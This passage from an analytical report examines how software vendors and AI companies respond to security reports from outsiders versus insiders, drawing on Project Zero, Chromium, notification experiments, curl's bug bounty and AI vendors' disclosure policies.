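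The same attack used a flaw in an audio decoder that Dolby supplies to many phone makers. Phones decode some incoming audio messages automatically, so an attacker could exploit the flaw without the owner touching anything. Samsung rated it Critical and patched it on 12 November 2025, 139 days after Project Zero told Dolby about it. Google, which employs the Project Zero team, rated it only Moderate and patched the Pixel 54 days after Samsung did.

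Google had reasons for this. Its criteria treated the decoder as a restricted part of the phone, so an attacker who took it over would still need a second flaw to go further. Google has since changed the criteria and would now rate a flaw of this type Critical. The Pixel team also told Project Zero that it did not receive Dolby's patch until 8 October. Even so, the case is hard to reconcile with a habit of favouring colleagues. It is also a better comparison than the averages because it compares responses to the same flaw.

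Dolby's response is closer to what outside researchers complain about. Project Zero had told Dolby that the flaw was highly exploitable and had sent technical details of a working attack, but Dolby's advisory told customers that on devices other than phones the usual result was "a media player crash or restart". Project Zero objected that even the most severe flaws of this kind usually result in a crash or restart, and that security teams normally rate a flaw by the most an attacker could achieve with it. Dolby may have played the flaw down partly because it distrusted an outsider, but a supplier also has a commercial interest in reassuring its customers, whoever found the flaw.

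Google responded better to a later report from the same researcher. In November 2025, five months after reporting BigWave, the researcher reported a very similar flaw in another Pixel driver, written by the same developers and with the same security impact. Google rated this one High at once and patched it in 71 days, whereas it had given BigWave a lower rating and taken much longer to patch it. According to Project Zero (2026), this was the first of that researcher's reports on Android drivers to get a patch within 90 days.

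This doesn't prove that Google treats employees and outsiders equally, since outsiders who report Pixel flaws might wait even longer than Project Zero does. But the whole industry is slow to fix flaws in phone hardware. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) studied the chipsets inside Android phones and found that Samsung had patches ready within 90 days for 46.9% of the flaws that outsiders reported, and Qualcomm for 19.9%. Qualcomm needed 348 days to reach 95%. Chipset makers may have to test a patch on hundreds of phone models and sometimes have radio equipment recertified. The study has no matching times for flaws that the manufacturers found themselves, so it can't show whether they patched those any faster.

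### The advantage of a feared and trusted reporter

Project Zero's high fix rate is a poor guide to how vendors respond to unknown researchers. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may act faster on Project Zero's reports because they trust the team and know that it will publish if they miss the deadline. The team's FAQ also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that came without a deadline.

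A rough comparison suggests that vendors fix flaws faster when Project Zero reports them than when the Zero Day Initiative does. The Initiative buys flaws from independent researchers and gives vendors 120 days to fix them. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to a fix stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Vendors other than Google took about 64 days on average to fix flaws reported by Project Zero between 2019 and 2021. Both groups are outsiders at nearly all of those companies, so employment doesn't explain the gap. Project Zero's shorter deadline probably explains part of it, since vendors tend to work towards the date they are given.

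Project Zero's researchers are colleagues of Google's Chrome developers, while external reporters are not. Lbath and colleagues found that Google fixed externally reported Chrome flaws in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023. Chrome flaws reported by Project Zero took about 30 days on average, or 40% less. This gap is weak evidence of favouritism, because Project Zero's reports also seem to be fixed faster at companies where it is an outsider. Those companies took 64 days to fix the flaws it reported, which is 33% to 46% less than the Zero Day Initiative's medians.

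So Project Zero gets faster fixes than other reporters do, and by about the same proportion at Google as elsewhere. If Google gave the team's reports much extra attention because they came from colleagues, the advantage should be larger there. The calculation is crude because it sets averages against medians, covers periods that only partly overlap, and compares different products. Project Zero and the other reporters may also find different kinds of flaw. The calculation could easily miss a modest preference for colleagues, but it gives no reason to think that Google's reviewers have one, since the deadline and the team's reputation would also produce faster fixes.

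Fix rates may also depend on how carefully reports are checked before they are sent. Lbath and colleagues compared programmes that report flaws to software maintainers. By November 2026 maintainers had fixed 165 of the 3,216 flaws (5%) that Anthropic had sent them directly, and 464 of the 1,871 Anthropic findings (25%) that a separate firm had reviewed. Google's AI agent Big Sleep, whose operators send a small number of selected reports, had a fix rate of 94%. Lbath and colleagues warn that the programmes also differ in their targets and in the validity, severity and age of their reports, so the method of reporting may not be the cause. Still, outsiders' results vary so widely that a single average would be a poor guide to most of them.

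### What Chromium's records show about insiders and outsiders

Chromium is a good place to compare employees' and outsiders' reports because its public database of flaws includes both. Sivagnanam and colleagues collected 21,422 security reports filed between September 2008 and February 2021.

To work out who had found each flaw, the researchers began with the reporter's email address and, where that was unclear, checked what else the person had filed or written. Some outsiders had told Google about a flaw privately, and an employee had then entered it in the database, so the researchers also checked who was copied into the discussion and who was credited in Chrome's release notes. They identified 9,537 valid external reports and 11,632 internal ones. Of the internal reports, 7,505 came from automated tools and 4,127 from human employees.

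Studies of fix times need to separate flaws reported by people from those reported by automated tools. On one day in July 2014, an automated tool reported 113 flaws, and Google marked them all as fixed later that day. Sivagnanam and colleagues left these flaws out of parts of their timing analysis. Counting such flaws as employees' findings would make Google seem to fix insiders' reports faster than it does.

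Employees and outsiders also found different kinds of flaws. In the version of the browser that ordinary users run, 43% of employees' classified findings were errors in handling memory limits, compared with 22% of outsiders'. Outsiders found more problems in the user interface. A larger share of employees' findings were rated High or Critical in severity. All these differences were statistically significant, so comparing the two groups' average fix times would mean comparing fixes for different mixes of flaws.

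The balance of sources is different for Firefox, whose own developers accounted for 69% of its vulnerability reports in a later study cited by Klischies and colleagues. In that study, both browsers' teams produced patches within 80 days on average, but the figure doesn't separate insiders' flaws from outsiders'. Sivagnanam and colleagues calculate fix times for all reports together, but they don't compare the two groups either. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) found that outsiders in the bounty programmes had contributed 28% of Chrome's patched flaws over three years and 24% of Firefox's. Both vendors clearly accepted many outside findings, but these percentages don't show how long the fixes took.

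Even a table of fix times by source would be hard to interpret, because employees and outsiders may report different mixes of severe and minor flaws. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vendor fixes every High flaw in 10 days and every Low flaw in 60. If employees report 60 High flaws and 40 Low ones, and outsiders report 40 High and 60 Low, then the employees' flaws take 30 days to fix on average and the outsiders' take 40, even though the vendor treats both groups alike.

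Comparing flaws with the same severity rating removes the gap in this example, but it can miss bias because the vendor assigns the ratings. Suppose outsiders had also found 60 High flaws and 40 Low ones, and the vendor wrongly rated 20 of their High flaws as Low. The database would look the same as if outsiders had really found 40 High flaws and 60 Low ones, with an average fix time of 40 days. Comparing flaws with equal ratings would again show no gap, even though 20 serious flaws had each waited 50 days too long because of who reported them.

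Severity may not predict fix times in the way this example assumes. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* found no meaningful link between the severity of a chipset flaw and the time taken to patch it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Handling Times in CPython* (2024), on the main version of the Python programming language, notes that earlier research has often failed to confirm such a link, and that severe flaws may take longer to analyse and repair. Without knowing how severity affects fix times in a given product, a researcher can't tell whether the difference in severity between insiders' and outsiders' flaws makes the vendor look more or less biased than it is.

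Missing severity ratings are another possible sign of neglect. In Chromium's database, 49% of valid external reports had no rating, compared with 21% of those from employees and 12% of those from automated tools. However, the researchers counted a report as valid unless Google had explicitly marked it invalid, so they included 6,130 reports that Google had closed as ones it would not fix. That label is meant for reports of problems that Google's staff could not reproduce or did not consider flaws. Many of the unrated external reports may have been among these.

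Among reports that Google had linked to the public version of the browser, the gap disappeared. In this group, 2.9% of external reports lacked a rating, compared with 3.5% of employees' reports. This does not prove that Google treated outside reports fairly, because someone at Google had to examine a report before linking it to a version. Any outside findings that reviewers had dismissed too quickly would be missing from this smaller group.

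The database's dates can also make vendors look faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders than they are. When an outsider reported a flaw privately and an employee entered it later, the database may show the later date. The recorded fix time then leaves out the days before the report was entered, which is when a neglected outside report would lose the most time.

Chromium's reports are public, so researchers could get around the problem with the ratings by asking independent experts to rate a sample of the flaws blind. If Google had rated flaws found by outsiders lower than the experts did, but not those found by employees, that would be good evidence of source discounting. Including flaws that Google refused to fix would show whether it had wrongly rejected outsiders' findings.

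## Does the sender of a security warning matter?

Vendors' records can't show whether vendors discount outsiders' reports, because employees and outsiders find different flaws. Researchers have avoided this problem by sending the same warning under different names to many website owners and hosting companies, then counting how many fixed the fault. The sender's name made at most a small difference, and roughly half the sites still had the fault weeks later, whoever sent the warning.

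### One warning, three senders

Hosting companies receive many reports that sites on their servers are spreading malware. Industry guides advise them to consider the sender's reputation when deciding which reports to handle first, and the Dutch internet provider KPN has a formal category of "trusted complainers". In *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* (2016), Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues tested whether the sender's reputation affects how recipients respond.

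Researchers took 486 websites that criminals had infected through Asprox, a network of hijacked computers. They randomly assigned each site to a control group that received no warning or to one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malware. The warnings differed only in the sender's address and in a link to clean-up advice on a website matching the sender. Each warning went to both the hosting company and the site's owner, and the researchers then checked the site for 16 days.

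| Sender | Clean after 16 days, first wave | Clean after 16 days, second wave |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 35% of 17 sites | 26% of 229 sites |
| Individual | 70% of 23 sites | 49% of 57 sites |
| University | 65% of 17 sites | 44% of 61 sites |
| StopBadware | 81% of 20 sites | 48% of 62 sites |

The warnings clearly worked, but the differences between senders were not statistically significant in either wave. StopBadware's lead over the university in the first wave came closest to significance (p = 0.10), but it was based on fewer than 40 sites. Across both waves, about 55% of the sites that the individual reported were clean, almost the same as for StopBadware. In the control group, 27% were clean. Sites that StopBadware reported were typically clean a day or two sooner, but this difference was not significant in the tests, which took timing into account.

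With about 80 sites per sender, the experiment could easily have missed a real gap of ten percentage points. None of the three accounts regularly sent such reports, so recipients could judge each sender by its type of organisation but not by its track record. Çetin and colleagues stress that many hosting companies work with reporters they have learned to trust. Of the 240 messages to site owners, 173 bounced, so the results mostly reflect how hosting companies behaved.

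The replies were a poor indicator of what recipients did. Of the 480 contacts, 89 replied, and only 11 of those replies clearly came from a person. Yet contacts that never replied had cleaned up 48% of their sites by the end.

### Trust and the fear of consequences

Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, found in a much larger experiment that the sender did matter. They looked for German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' IP addresses. A German court had recently ruled against a site owner for leaving this setting off.

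The researchers randomly assigned 4,594 owners to a control group or to one of 18 combinations of sender, medium and message. The sender was a computer science group at one university, a law group at another, or a private citizen. The message described a privacy problem, a breach of data protection law, or a breach that could lead to a fine. The table gives the share of owners who had fixed the problem about a month later, before any reminders went out. In the control group, 7% had fixed it.

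| What varied | Most effective | Middle | Least effective | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Law group, 45.0% | Citizen, 40.1% | Computer scientists, 38.6% | 6.4 points |
| Medium | Letter, 44.4% | – | Email, 33.7% | 10.7 points |
| Message | Law and fines, 49.9% | Law only, 43.4% | Privacy, 30.4% | 19.5 points |

Among the senders, only the difference between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant. After reminders, the shares rose to 59.7% for the law group, 56.1% for the citizen and 54.0% for the computer scientists. These figures are less reliable because the researchers mistakenly mentioned fines in every reminder letter from the law group.

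Trust in the sender does not seem to explain whether owners acted on a warning. In a follow-up survey of 477 owners, the citizen's warnings seemed the least trustworthy, and some people who received the citizen's letters wondered why a stranger would pay for a stamp to tell them about a website setting. Owners still acted on the citizen's warnings about as often as on the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients considered whether the sender might cause them trouble. A lawyer or a citizen with an unclear motive might, but a computer scientist probably would not. The researchers did not collect the data to test this explanation, though it fits the large effect of mentioning fines.

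It also fits earlier experiments that they review. In one, researchers sent some warnings through Google's service for website owners and others from a University of California, Berkeley email account. Google's fame made no significant difference.

People who respond to pressure from a warning's sender still treat equally good findings unequally. A researcher who is ignored because they exert no pressure needs a publication deadline, such as the one Project Zero sets, while a researcher who isn't believed needs better evidence or a better reputation.

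The sender may have mattered so little in this experiment partly because recipients could check the claim themselves. The researchers ran a free testing tool under another name, and 47% of the owners they had warned appear to have used it. In the survey, almost a third of those who explained why they trusted the warning mentioned being able to verify it.

### Campaigns with a single sender

Most researchers who warn organisations in bulk use one sender throughout, so their results can't isolate the effect of the sender. They do show how often recipients ignore a valid warning. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) reviewed ten such campaigns. In most of those that relied on email, recipients fixed between 2% and about 30% of the problems.

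Maintainers may not fix a flaw even when a patch is ready. In *Eradicating the Unseen*, Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi (2025) found the same exploitable flaw in 1,756 open-source projects, many of them rated critical in severity. They built a system that generated a patch for each project and reported the flaw to its maintainers. By publication, maintainers had fixed 14% of the reported flaws.

In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied online services that text private links to their customers. At 177 services, anyone who obtained such a link could see personal data, in some cases including bank details. The researchers could find contact details for only 150 of these services, and sent each one instructions for reproducing the problem, with a video or other evidence. Eighteen responded and seven fixed the problem.

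One company later explained that it received so many fraudulent bug reports that it "had assumed our disclosure email was also a scam". When the researchers telephoned services that had not responded within 30 days, they reached teams at four of them, and three then acknowledged the problem. So at least some services had not responded because nobody had read or believed the message.

Public bodies did only slightly better. In *Your Vulnerability Disclosure Is Important To Us*, Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2023) found a way to send emails that appeared to come from government bodies and passed the standard authenticity checks. In February 2023 they warned 89 Dutch municipalities that a supplier's software left them open to this kind of forgery. Dutch rules require municipalities to have a procedure for outside reports, but only half had one. Of those that did, just under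 40% fixed the problem, and about half had neither replied nor fixed it after 90 days. Of those without a procedure, more than 70% did not fix it. In Belgium, 48 emails to municipalities and provinces brought one reply and no action.

The same researchers also sent freedom-of-information requests to 114 Dutch municipalities they had tried to warn, asking for their policies on outside reports. The law required an answer, and all 114 replied within ten weeks. The requests and the warnings aren't perfectly comparable, since a request for documents contains no claim that anyone has to believe, and different staff may have handled it. But the replies suggest that the municipalities ignored the warnings mainly because nobody had to deal with them.

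Eleven municipalities looked up the sender's details in the national population register around the time of the warnings. Other recipients rejected the report without disputing the facts. The Dutch national cybersecurity team confirmed the problem but did not consider it a security issue, and one company's bug bounty team called it out of scope even after the researchers explained that it affected all customers of the company's hosted services.

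### The French maritime comparison

One recent study appears to show that warnings make no difference. In March 2026, Vallet and Monnier scanned the internet-facing systems of 129 shipping companies, ports and related organisations (*Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector*, 2026). They sent private reports about 43 of the domains and scanned again in November. By then, 23 of 44 serious findings (52%) were gone from the domains they had reported on, compared with 19 of 35 (54%) from the others.

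Vallet and Monnier conclude that a single private email did not change how many problems organisations fixed. Their comparison is too weak to support this. They did not assign the reports at random or explain how they chose the recipients. The two groups also differed from the start. The domains with a report averaged about 1.1 serious findings and the others about 0.4, so the reports seem to have gone mainly to the most exposed organisations. If those organisations were also slower to fix things, the comparison would hide any benefit from the reports.

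Some of the group without reports may have known about the problem anyway. The researchers reconstructed their list of recipients from copies of sent emails and acknowledge that it may be incomplete. In April the maritime newspaper Le marin ran an article about the study, which could have prompted anyone in the industry to check their systems. The samples are also so small that a true effect of 20 percentage points in either direction would fit the results. And a scan in November could not show whether a warning had led to a fix in March rather than September.

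The randomised experiments are much better evidence, and in both of them warnings raised the share of fixed sites, from 27% to about 53% in Çetin and colleagues' study and from 9% to 57% by the end of Maass and colleagues'. The maritime study does show that many serious problems disappear within eight months without a private report. A developer that fixes a flaw months after an outsider reported it may therefore not have been responding to the report.

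### Why hosting companies leave credible warnings alone

For *Behind the Curtain*, Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2025) interviewed 24 people at hosting companies and web agencies, from owners to support staff, about what happens when their company receives a security warning.

Most interviewees said they judged a warning by its evidence, such as server logs or a working demonstration. Some looked more closely at a report if it came from a random-looking Gmail address, but they still read it. Interviewees had mixed opinions of individual researchers. One complained that anyone can call themselves a security researcher, including a teenager who thinks it's dangerous for a server to reveal its version number. Interviewees generally gave prompt attention to reports from established security companies.

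Interviewees may exaggerate how carefully they weigh evidence, but their claims have some independent support. In an earlier test that Çetin and colleagues describe, researchers sent hosting companies false abuse reports, and only 3 of 22 companies suspended a customer's account without evidence.

The interviewees mostly left credible warnings alone because they thought someone else was responsible for the problem. Almost all would remove a phishing page or malware. But if a customer's website only had a flaw that an attacker might use one day, many would at most forward the warning, because their contracts made customers responsible for their own code. An employee of a large provider said that about 50 people in one business unit served hundreds of thousands of clients. Repairing a customised site could also break it and leave the provider liable. Hosting fees are too low to pay for that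 work, and staff have to get through each ticket quickly. One web agency also held back updates partly to encourage customers to buy a new version.

The sender mattered little in the Asprox experiment partly because the warnings were about active malware, which hosting companies already regard as their job to remove. If the warnings had been about flaws that nobody had yet exploited, the sender's reputation might have mattered more, or companies might have done so little that reputation could hardly make a difference.

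### How much of the silence is about the sender

In the German experiment, 61.4% of the owners warned by the computer scientists had not fixed the problem before the reminders, compared with 55.0% of those warned by the law group, the most effective sender. Changing the sender therefore reduced inaction by roughly a tenth. The Asprox experiment found no reliable effect of the sender. So when the sender is a stranger, most inaction has other causes, including wrong addresses, busy staff and disputes over whose problem it is.

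But every sender in these two experiments was an outsider, so neither experiment compared a stranger's warning with a colleague's. That difference could be larger. In one campaign in Chen and van der Ham-de Vos's review, an internet provider emailed its own customers about insecure devices, and 75% of them fixed the problem. When the provider restricted their connections instead, 87% did. Some would have fixed it anyway, and a provider has power over its customers that a colleague usually lacks. Still, an existing relationship may matter more than which kind of stranger sends the warning.

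Inertia should also be less of an excuse for AI developers than for these recipients. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos distinguish between notifying the operators of existing systems about a known flaw and disclosing a new flaw to the vendor that made the product. AI developers are vendors. They built the model, employ security staff, and can't pass a flaw in it on to a supplier. In Maass and colleagues' survey, by contrast, a fifth of the website owners had not known that Google Analytics was running on their site. Vendors can respond to reports far better than website owners, as they did with Project Zero's. An AI company's failure to answer a report is therefore somewhat better evidence of a decision than a municipality's would be.

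Large companies resemble AI developers more closely than small website owners do. Neef, Schlunke and Hennig (2025), in *Do (Not) Tell Me About My Insecurities*, found that the share of Germany's 40 leading listed companies with a disclosure programme rose from 50% in 2023 to over 90% in 2025. Only a fifth of the companies answered the researchers' questions, and those that did named a lack of staff and the uneven quality of reports as drawbacks. An earlier study they cite found that, before opening a programme, some companies distrusted the people who report flaws. Once the programmes were running, their problems included poor reports and difficulty finding the employee responsible for a product.

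A jailbreak or a dangerous capability is also harder to confirm than a website setting, so staff deciding whether to investigate one may have little to go on besides the sender's name. The Asprox experiment offers some evidence against this worry. When the attackers hid the infections better in the second wave, clean-up rates fell for all three senders, but the gap between the unknown individual and StopBadware did not widen.

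## Bug bounty programmes and the flood of invalid reports

A software project that pays for security reports can get one every day from a stranger, and most of these reports are wrong, trivial or already known. Checking them takes skilled people away from other work, including fixing real flaws. This burden is the best justification companies have for being slow to believe outsiders, and one widely used project has published enough figures to test it.

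### How invalid reports closed curl's bounty

curl is a free tool for transferring data over the internet. It runs in phones, cars and televisions, with perhaps thirty billion installations. Seven maintainers assess its security reports, few of them working on curl full time. Daniel Stenberg, who founded the project and still leads it, regularly blogs about what they receive.

Between its opening in 2019 and July 2025, the bounty paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, according to *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025). But only about 5% of the reports received by then in 2025 were valid, a much lower share than in earlier years. Language models had made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. About 20% of the year's reports were obviously "AI slop", as maintainers call such reports, and Stenberg suspected that AI had a part in many of the other bad ones.

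According to the Linux news site LWN, curl's lead developer next added a form asking reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He also banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. In early 2026 the project received 20 reports, none of which described a real vulnerability, according to *sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation*, by the bounty platform Bugcrowd. curl stopped paying bounties at the end of January. It moved its reports to GitHub, found the tools there inadequate, and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards.

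Reports then became better and more frequent. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them identified confirmed vulnerabilities, as high a share as before the slop began (Stenberg, 2026, *High-Quality Chaos*). Nearly all the reporters still used AI. By mid-November curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the bounty had produced in its first six years.

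Ending the payments may have driven away people who were submitting guesses for money. Programmes that pay have continued to struggle with invalid reports. In October 2026 Google suspended its bounty for open-source software, which had paid up to $31,337 for a flaw, and said that the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid (Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*). But maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same improvement as curl. These projects can't all have just stopped paying, so better AI tools probably explain much of the improvement.

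### What each real flaw costs to find

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours each. If 5% of reports are valid, the team has to check an average of 20 to find one real flaw, which takes 30 to 240 person-hours. The table uses a middle value of 3.5 person-hours per report (three and a half people for an hour each) for both periods, although reports have since become longer.

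| Period | Reports per week | Share confirmed | Hours per real flaw | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | about 2 | 5% | 70 | 7 |
| Spring 2026 | about 7 | 15% | 23 | 25 |

Each real flaw took much less work to find, but the team's total workload more than tripled. The table also leaves out the work of writing a patch, tracing when the flaw first appeared and drafting a public notice once a report proves valid. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) described spending almost all his days on reports and worrying about his colleagues' health. Good reports, like bad ones, can therefore overwhelm a project.

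curl accepted no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026, so that its maintainers could rest. Customers with paid support contracts kept their full service. A stranger with a serious finding would have had to wait until August, while a customer could have raised the same problem immediately. The project treated sources unequally and said so openly, and its reason was exhaustion, not distrust. Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. He also acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained from it.

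The maintainers have also raised their threshold for calling a problem a low-severity vulnerability instead of "just a bug". The new threshold applies to everyone who submits a report, but a researcher whose finding would have counted as a vulnerability a year earlier could easily mistake the change for a personal snub.

### Rates at other programmes

Validity rates vary too much between programmes for any one of them to justify a general suspicion of outsiders. Mozilla rejected five or six reports a month as invalid in 2025, less than 10% of those it received, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*. That figure may not count duplicates or harmless bugs, so it isn't directly comparable with curl's 5%. Even so, a Mozilla reviewer who assumed a report was wrong would usually have been mistaken.

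Bugcrowd's queue of reports awaiting triage grew by 334% in three weeks of March 2026, almost entirely because of poor submissions. Its clients include OpenAI (Computing, *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). In August, Apple capped the number of open reports, which raised concern that credible ones would wait longer (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*).

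Many valid reports are also minor. Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, collected HackerOne data up to January 2019. Among the 3,000 most recently disclosed reports, 38% had low or no severity and 28% had high or critical severity.

### Whether known senders do better

At curl in 2026, some well-known senders had a lower share of their reports confirmed as vulnerabilities than the average for all reporters, most of whom had never sent the project anything before. A company could save time by reading only reports from people it has reason to trust, but a sender's reputation may be a poor guide to whether a report is valid.

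In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source code, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, or 11% (Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In June, an engineer from Trail of Bits, a security firm, spent a week on curl's code and listed 22 issues, and the project treated one as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). An earlier scan with Anthropic's Mythos model labelled five flaws "confirmed", and curl's team agreed on one.

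These senders may still have been better at finding real problems. Another 36 of the scanner's 45 findings were ordinary bugs, so 91% identified something worth fixing, compared with roughly 60% of the year's other reports. The scanner's severity ratings were poor, and the stricter threshold also applied to its findings. The Trail of Bits list covered issues of varying seriousness, so its author may not have meant them all as vulnerabilities. Curl's team could infer from a sender's good reputation that there was probably something to fix, but not how serious it was.

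If the team had rejected reports because AI had helped to produce them, it could have missed a serious flaw. On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used the same scanner to report a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. Stenberg called it one of the worst in curl in a long time, and the project rated it High, a rating it had last given in 2023. The report included everything needed to reproduce the attack. The maintainers confirmed the flaw within hours and brought their next release forward by two weeks.

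### What skipping strangers would lose

Older HackerOne figures give a rough estimate of what a company would lose by ignoring people without a strong record. Walshe and Simpson found that the platform's top 100 users had submitted 40,690 of almost 72,000 vulnerability reports, and everyone else had submitted the remaining 43% or so. The average programme received 156 valid reports a year, 13 of them critical.

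Suppose a programme read only the top 100 users' reports, and that those users sent the same share of its valid reports as they did across the whole platform. It would miss about 68 valid reports a year, including roughly six critical ones if severity did not depend on the sender. At 3.5 hours per report, the figure for curl, it would save about 4,800 hours a year if 5% of the skipped reports were valid, or 1,600 hours if 15% were, which is the work of between one and three full-time employees.

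The estimate combines one small project's working habits with other organisations' data from before AI-written reports arrived. A company that has one person read each report would save less time from the policy. Most companies would also trust more than 100 people, and so miss fewer flaws. But the estimate does quantify the trade-off between staff time and missed flaws. A large company could easily pay three people to avoid missing six critical flaws a year, though a volunteer project couldn't.

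A rule like this would also keep new reporters from becoming trusted, because everyone on the list was once unknown. Walshe and Simpson cite an earlier study in which more than half of all bug hunters had submitted only one report.

### When several groups find the same flaw

Duplicate reports waste time, but they are also evidence that other people can find the same flaw. In April 2026, software maintainers on the oss-security mailing list began discussing whether they should still keep AI-discovered flaws secret until a fix was ready. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography for Red Hat's version of Linux, wrote that his team was receiving "duplicate reports of the same issue found by multiple independent groups" before the secrecy period ended.

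If several honest researchers have used public AI models to find the same flaw, an attacker may have found it too. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should treat such flaws as already public and fix them openly, since secrecy slows the work. A contributor posting for the company ROI AI objected that open reports put maintainers under pressure and help attackers. The contributor also suggested using duplicate reports to decide what to fix first, and Bachmeyer partly agreed, because a flaw that many people find is probably easy to find.

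Duplicates make it less harmful to reject one valid report by mistake, because someone else may send the same finding. If reviewers wrongly reject 40% of valid reports at random, the chance that they reject three separate reports of one flaw is 0.4³, or about 6%. But a company that ignores all strangers isn't making random mistakes, and will reject all three reports if strangers sent them. The flaw then stays open, and the three reports suggest that attackers could find it just as easily, so duplicates make a systematic bias against outsiders more dangerous.

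Agreement between reports is weaker evidence that a flaw is real when the senders used the same AI model, because they may have repeated the same error. A working demonstration of the flaw is better evidence than a second report.

### Slow replies, disputes and wrong rejections

Bug hunters also complain about the process. Akgul and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed them for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, and found that their most serious problem was poor communication, including companies that did not respond and disputes over reports. These accounts come only from the hunters, and one whose report was worthless may feel as badly treated as one whose report was good.

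Response times suggest that HackerOne's programmes usually replied to reports, at least in 2019. The platform's standard allowed five days for a first response and ten for triage. Organisations met it in 97% of cases on average, although five organisations met it less than 20% of the time. But a prompt reply may still be wrong, as when Anthropic mistakenly closed Rehberger's report after an hour.

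A project that receives many reports can still answer the people who send them. In September 2025, when most of its reports were invalid, curl's team sent a first response within an hour on average (Stenberg, 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). The project's policy is also to explain every rejection. Bachmeyer wrote that many other projects now discard AI-generated submissions, and that most maintainers have probably stopped notifying the senders of invalid ones.

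Disputes over a flaw's severity can continue after it is fixed. In December 2025 curl fixed an error in how it checked website certificates but decided that the conditions for exploiting it were too unlikely for it to count as a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles disputes over the public catalogue of software flaws. MITRE asked curl for its reasoning three times and ruled in the project's favour in June 2026, in a decision that mostly repeated curl's own explanation.

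Reviewers are also sometimes unsure of their verdicts. One Friday in April, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then reclassified it as an ordinary bug (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*).

Valid reports that a company wrongly rejected are the hardest errors to count, because most companies keep rejected reports private. A low validity rate may include some of these errors, since the company decides which reports are valid. curl is unusual in publishing rejected reports as well as accepted ones. Independent experts could review a sample, as they could with Chromium's, to see whether the team dismissed valid reports more often when they came from newcomers. Without such a check, a company can't use its rejection rate to prove that its distrust of newcomers is justified.

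### When a sender's record is a fair filter

Bugcrowd suspends people for 30 days after ten invalid reports in a row. If reports are independent, someone who is right half the time has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being suspended after their first ten reports, compared with 60% for someone who is right 5% of the time. The rule therefore suspends many careless reporters and almost no very reliable ones. But someone with a 15% success rate, about average for curl in 2026, would have a 20% chance of suspension, so a strict reviewer could exclude useful people.

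This rule judges people by their own reports, so it works only if they can't open another account. If banned users can return as newcomers, they lower the success rate of newcomers as a group, which gives reviewers more statistical reason to distrust honest beginners. Bugcrowd now requires people to verify their identity after ten failures in a row.

A company can also filter by evidence. Google's bounty programmes now favour short reports containing a reproducer, meaning a file or script that triggers the flaw (Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). An unknown researcher can supply a reproducer just as a famous firm can. Stenberg has found that AI tools now make them easy to produce. Mozilla's reviewers don't let AI filter reports, because it might reject a real flaw.

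When staff are scarce, it is reasonable to use a sender's record to decide which reports to read first or how many the sender may submit in a week. But a company misses real flaws when it treats having no record like having a bad one, or uses the record to decide whether to look at the evidence at all. Seventy hours of checking is a lot of work for a volunteer project to find one minor flaw, but it is little work for an AI company if it uncovers a dangerous one.

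## Unsolicited reports to AI companies

Most of the 264 AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied did not tell outsiders whether they wanted reports about a model's behaviour. Only 18% mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that dealt with a particular kind of flaw, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads), 45% of harmful output and 27% of jailbreaks.

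The vendors came from lists that Gartner, a market research company, publishes in nine product categories, so the sample includes many makers of chatbots, coding assistants and data-science tools as well as OpenAI, Google and Meta. Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI, so the percentages are based on few policies: 10 of 14 for prompt injection, 10 of 22 for harmful output and 3 of 11 for jailbreaks. If one more vendor had accepted reports of jailbreaks, that figure would have risen from 27% to 36%.

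When a policy defined a flaw by the damage it did to a system, such as letting one customer read another's data, the vendor accepted it 91% of the time. Vendors were much less willing to accept flaws that consisted only of text a model had written.

Piao and colleagues sorted the vendors into three profiles, using the policies they had collected by August 2025.

| Profile | Vendors | How they handle reports of AI flaws |
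|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | 9 give detailed guidance, 29 add AI to their ordinary rules, 8 offer a separate channel without rewards |
| Silent | 115 | They take security reports but do not mention AI |
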